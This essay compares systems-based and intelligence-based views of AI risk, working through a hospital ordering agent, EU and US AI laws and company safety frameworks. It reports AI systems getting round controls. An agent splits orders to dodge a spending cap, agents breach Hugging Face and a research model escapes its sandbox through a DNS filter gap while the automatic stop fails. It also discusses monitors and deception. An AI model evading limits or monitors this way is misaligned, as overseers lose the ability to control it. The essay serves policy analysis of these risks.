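The hospitals could learn from the medicine agent's mistakes, some of which would be terrible for patients. But MIRI points out that trial and error is no use if the first serious error kills everyone. Analysing hazards in advance is better than waiting for accidents, though it still depends on people imagining the right hazards.

Fixed barriers can also fail when a system looks for ways round them. If the hospitals limit each order to £10,000, an agent trained to prevent shortages may learn to split a £90,000 order into ten. Even a simple program could find that workaround by trial and error. A more capable agent might persuade a pharmacist to raise the limit or find a supplier whose software doesn't enforce it. Carlucci and colleagues used a method called FRAM to study how safeguards weaken in everyday use, and they warn that the method assumes nobody is deliberately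 evading the controls.

Limits on general capability miss dangers that need almost none. Suppose a shortage leaves a supplier with 80 doses for every 100 that hospitals need, and the supplier fills the same share of every order. Each hospital uses a one-line program that divides its need by the share it received last time:

| Round | Total doses ordered | Share of each order filled |
|---|---|---|
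| 1 | 100 | 80% |
| 2 | 125 | 64% |
| 3 | 156 | 51% |
| 4 | 195 | 41% |

The supplier still sends out 80 doses each round. But by the fourth round, a small clinic that orders only what it needs gets 41% of its order instead of 80%, and the manufacturer sees demand that doesn't exist. No capability test would find a problem in any of these programs, and Aguirre would put them among the least worrying kinds of AI. The solution is to change how the programs interact, for instance by having the supplier divide doses by patient numbers instead of order size.

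### Where the two views agree and conflict

The same measure can look quite different from each view:

| Measure | On the systems view | On the intelligence view |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Helps: a fault has fewer ways to spread | Helps: the agent has fewer ways to gain power |
| An off switch and reserves | Helps: people have time to recover | Helps, if the agent can't interfere with the switch |
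| Incident reporting | Helps: near misses reveal hazards | Helps, but a capable agent might hide its failures |
| Gradual release | Helps: small accidents come first | Helps less: a clean record may mean little |
| A highly capable AI monitor | May harm: it adds complexity and can fail too | Helps: a weaker monitor might miss deception |
| Narrow models instead of general ones | Mixed: they may not notice absurd commands | Helps: they can't plan against people |
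| A halt past a set level | Leaves existing hazards in place | Helps: nobody builds what people can't control |

Limited permissions and usable off switches have the strongest support because they work against both accidents and deliberate evasion. Reserves should accompany an off switch, because hospitals with only a day's supply left can't risk shutting the system down.

The details of reporting are harder to agree on. If a hospital published how quickly its monitors respond and which orders they ignore, other hospitals could learn from it, but so could an attacker or a capable agent. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, which is a reasonable compromise.

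The two views conflict over whether to use narrow models. If someone types 10,000 vials instead of 1,000, a narrow ordering program may buy them, while a general model could recognise the mistake. The knowledge that lets the general model catch the error also makes it more dangerous if its aims are wrong. The hospitals could let a general model flag unusual orders but not place any.

The conflict over variety, which is also behind the dispute about nonproliferation, is harder to avoid. Models from ten developers are less likely to share a fault than models from two. But if each developer had an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the yearly chance of at least one loss of control would be about 10% with ten developers and 2% with two. The hospitals can avoid this choice as long as weaker models are good enough for ordering medicines, because having ten developers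 of weak models doesn't add to the risk of losing control. The two views conflict most over models close to the level of capability at which people might lose control of them.

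## Which view do current laws and company safety rules follow?

A single law can draw on both views, as the European Union's AI Act does. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the law regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, which follows the systems view. It regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, which is closer to the intelligence view.

### The European Union's AI Act

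The Act's high-risk rules depend on what people use a system for. They cover eight areas, including hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. An AI program used as a safety component in an electricity supply is high-risk even if it can do nothing else. Its provider has to manage the risks, check the quality of the data and make sure a person can oversee and stop the program. The provider of a far more intelligent model that only writes film reviews has none of these duties.

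Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that an organisation also takes on the provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. For example, a hospital would take on these duties if it gave a general chatbot power over emergency patients by turning it into a tool for deciding whom to treat first.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate that number is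 to multiply the model's parameters by the number of word fragments it trained on, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. The European Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose systemic risk.

Training compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If better methods cut the calculations needed by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take about 0.6 × 10²⁵ in two years. The presumption would no longer apply to it, even though its abilities would be the same. Training compute is also the same whether the finished model can only answer questions or has the passwords to a bank.

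The rules closer to the intelligence view are taking effect first. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. But *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amendment this year postponed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Others, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, now start in August 2028. The duties in the eight areas haven't changed. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time. Someone who holds the systems view could object to the delay itself, because for another year the Act will do more about a leading chatbot than about a faulty program in a power grid, although older safety laws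 still apply to the grid.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk.

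Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. None of these requires superintelligence, and the definition depends more on the amount of harm than on the model's intelligence. But a narrow program that caused the same harm would fall outside the law.

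New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York also applies its duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

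The revenue test spares start-ups and universities a lot of paperwork, but lower revenue doesn't make a company's model safer. A company with $50 million in revenue and several billion from investors could train a model as dangerous as any larger competitor's. In California, it would have to report incidents but not publish a framework.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it against its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attack on a software project in July injured nobody and deceived an outsider rather than its developer, so a similar attack in California probably wouldn't count. From the systems view, leaving out near misses is a serious gap.

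The following table applies these laws to some of the systems discussed earlier:

| System | EU high-risk rules | EU and state rules for the most advanced general models |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety component in a power grid | Covered | Not covered |
| Program that predicts which job applicants will be arrested | Covered | Not covered |
| The selling program in the 2010 flash crash | Not covered | Not covered |
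| Narrow model that predicts toxicity, used only for research | Not covered | Not covered |
| Automated nuclear launch program | Not covered | Not covered |
| Leading general model | Covered only in a listed use | Covered |

The selling program doesn't meet the EU AI Act's definition of AI because it only followed a rule that people had written. The Act doesn't cover the launch program either, because it exempts purely military systems. Both may still be regulated, since financial regulators and military commanders have their own rules for them. Harm from many programs together, such as the hospitals' one-line ordering programs, is a harder gap to close because each program is too simple for any of these laws to cover.

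### The White House accord

The US government has relied on promises instead of a law. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in September 2026 between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee that reviews compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.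 Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

"Super Intelligence" in the accord's name is the administration's term for AI, so it doesn't show that the accord follows the intelligence view. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition. The commitments follow the systems view's concern with how organisations handle risk, and would also suit a bank or an airline. A developer that didn't sign has no duties under the accord, however powerful its models are. How much the audits achieve will depend on the standards the auditors use and on how freely they can criticise the companies that pay them.

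### What triggers the companies' own rules

The leading companies' rules mostly depend on whether a model has particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracks. The 2025 version tracks abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High, OpenAI doesn't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

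In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also has thresholds for particular abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons and speeding up AI research.

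These triggers lie between the two views. Like Carlsmith's conditions, they don't require general intelligence. The thresholds for self-improvement and AI research are closest to the intelligence view, because they guard against an intelligence explosion.

OpenAI also has a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adds manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks. It defines loss of control partly as being unable to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could happen with a model of any intelligence. The definition also includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. This part closely follows California's law.

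A capability threshold can miss a mediocre model that is connected to a dangerous system. If a water company let a model well below the High threshold for hacking control its chemical pumps, the model could endanger the people drinking the water regardless of its hacking score. Thresholds are also only as reliable as the tests for them, and some of Anthropic's tests have already become too easy for its models.

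### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI responded to a crossed threshold largely with systems measures. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. By then it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. It isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which it estimated used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It also required stronger evidence throughout training that models were behaving as intended, a measure closer to the intelligence view.

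Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause, saying its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Neither company stopped developing stronger models.

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI reached the live internet during a training run, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

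According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the automatic stop had failed. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause a job if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most serious alerts.

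OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules it now follows:

- **Training without live internet access.** This is a systems measure, because it limits what a model can reach whatever the model is trying to do. OpenAI has its strongest models continually look for ways out.
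- **A central stop.** This is also a systems measure. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes software that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room itself fails, the output stops too.
- **Safety cases.** The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but the argument can include evidence about a model's aims as well as its surroundings, so it can serve either view. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

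The 35 seconds begin when somebody, or the monitoring software, decides to stop the job. If the automatic stop had worked this way in September, the agent would have lost its connection after about 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours. Noticing the problem would have taken nearly all of those 16 minutes, so faster detection would now help more than a faster switch.

The balance between the two views also changes as a model gets closer to the public. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once its staff use a model for real work, the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's alignment, along with monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests. A safety review comes before each move. This order makes sense, but isolation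 is weakest just when the model gains access to the systems OpenAI uses to build its successors.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

The clearest policy based on the intelligence view is still only a proposal. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories, who included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted the prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The prohibition would therefore not cover power-grid software or trading programs.

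The main objection is that this is hard to turn into a law. Suppose a model beats every human at 97 of 100 tasks but can't reliably count the mugs in a picture. A court would have to decide whether 97 is "essentially all", and a company could stay legal by leaving one weakness in place. The choice of test matters too, as GPT-5's two very different scores for general intelligence show. A prohibition on development would also have to apply before training, when there is no finished model to test.

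Supporters of a limit on training compute can answer that laws often use a measurable stand-in for what they are meant to prevent. International nuclear rules classify uranium as highly enriched from 20%, although weapons usually use uranium enriched well beyond that. A compute limit could work the same way, but unlike the physics of uranium, training methods change, and regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as those methods improve.

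OpenAI has since proposed a milder version of the idea. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants agreed limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, which would rise as developers showed that their safeguards worked. One measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking from ten equally likely words. Perplexity is easier to measure than superintelligence and closer to a test of general ability than a hacking score is. But a model can get better at hacking through later training that hardly improves its prediction of ordinary text, so OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. It hasn't said where the first limit should be.
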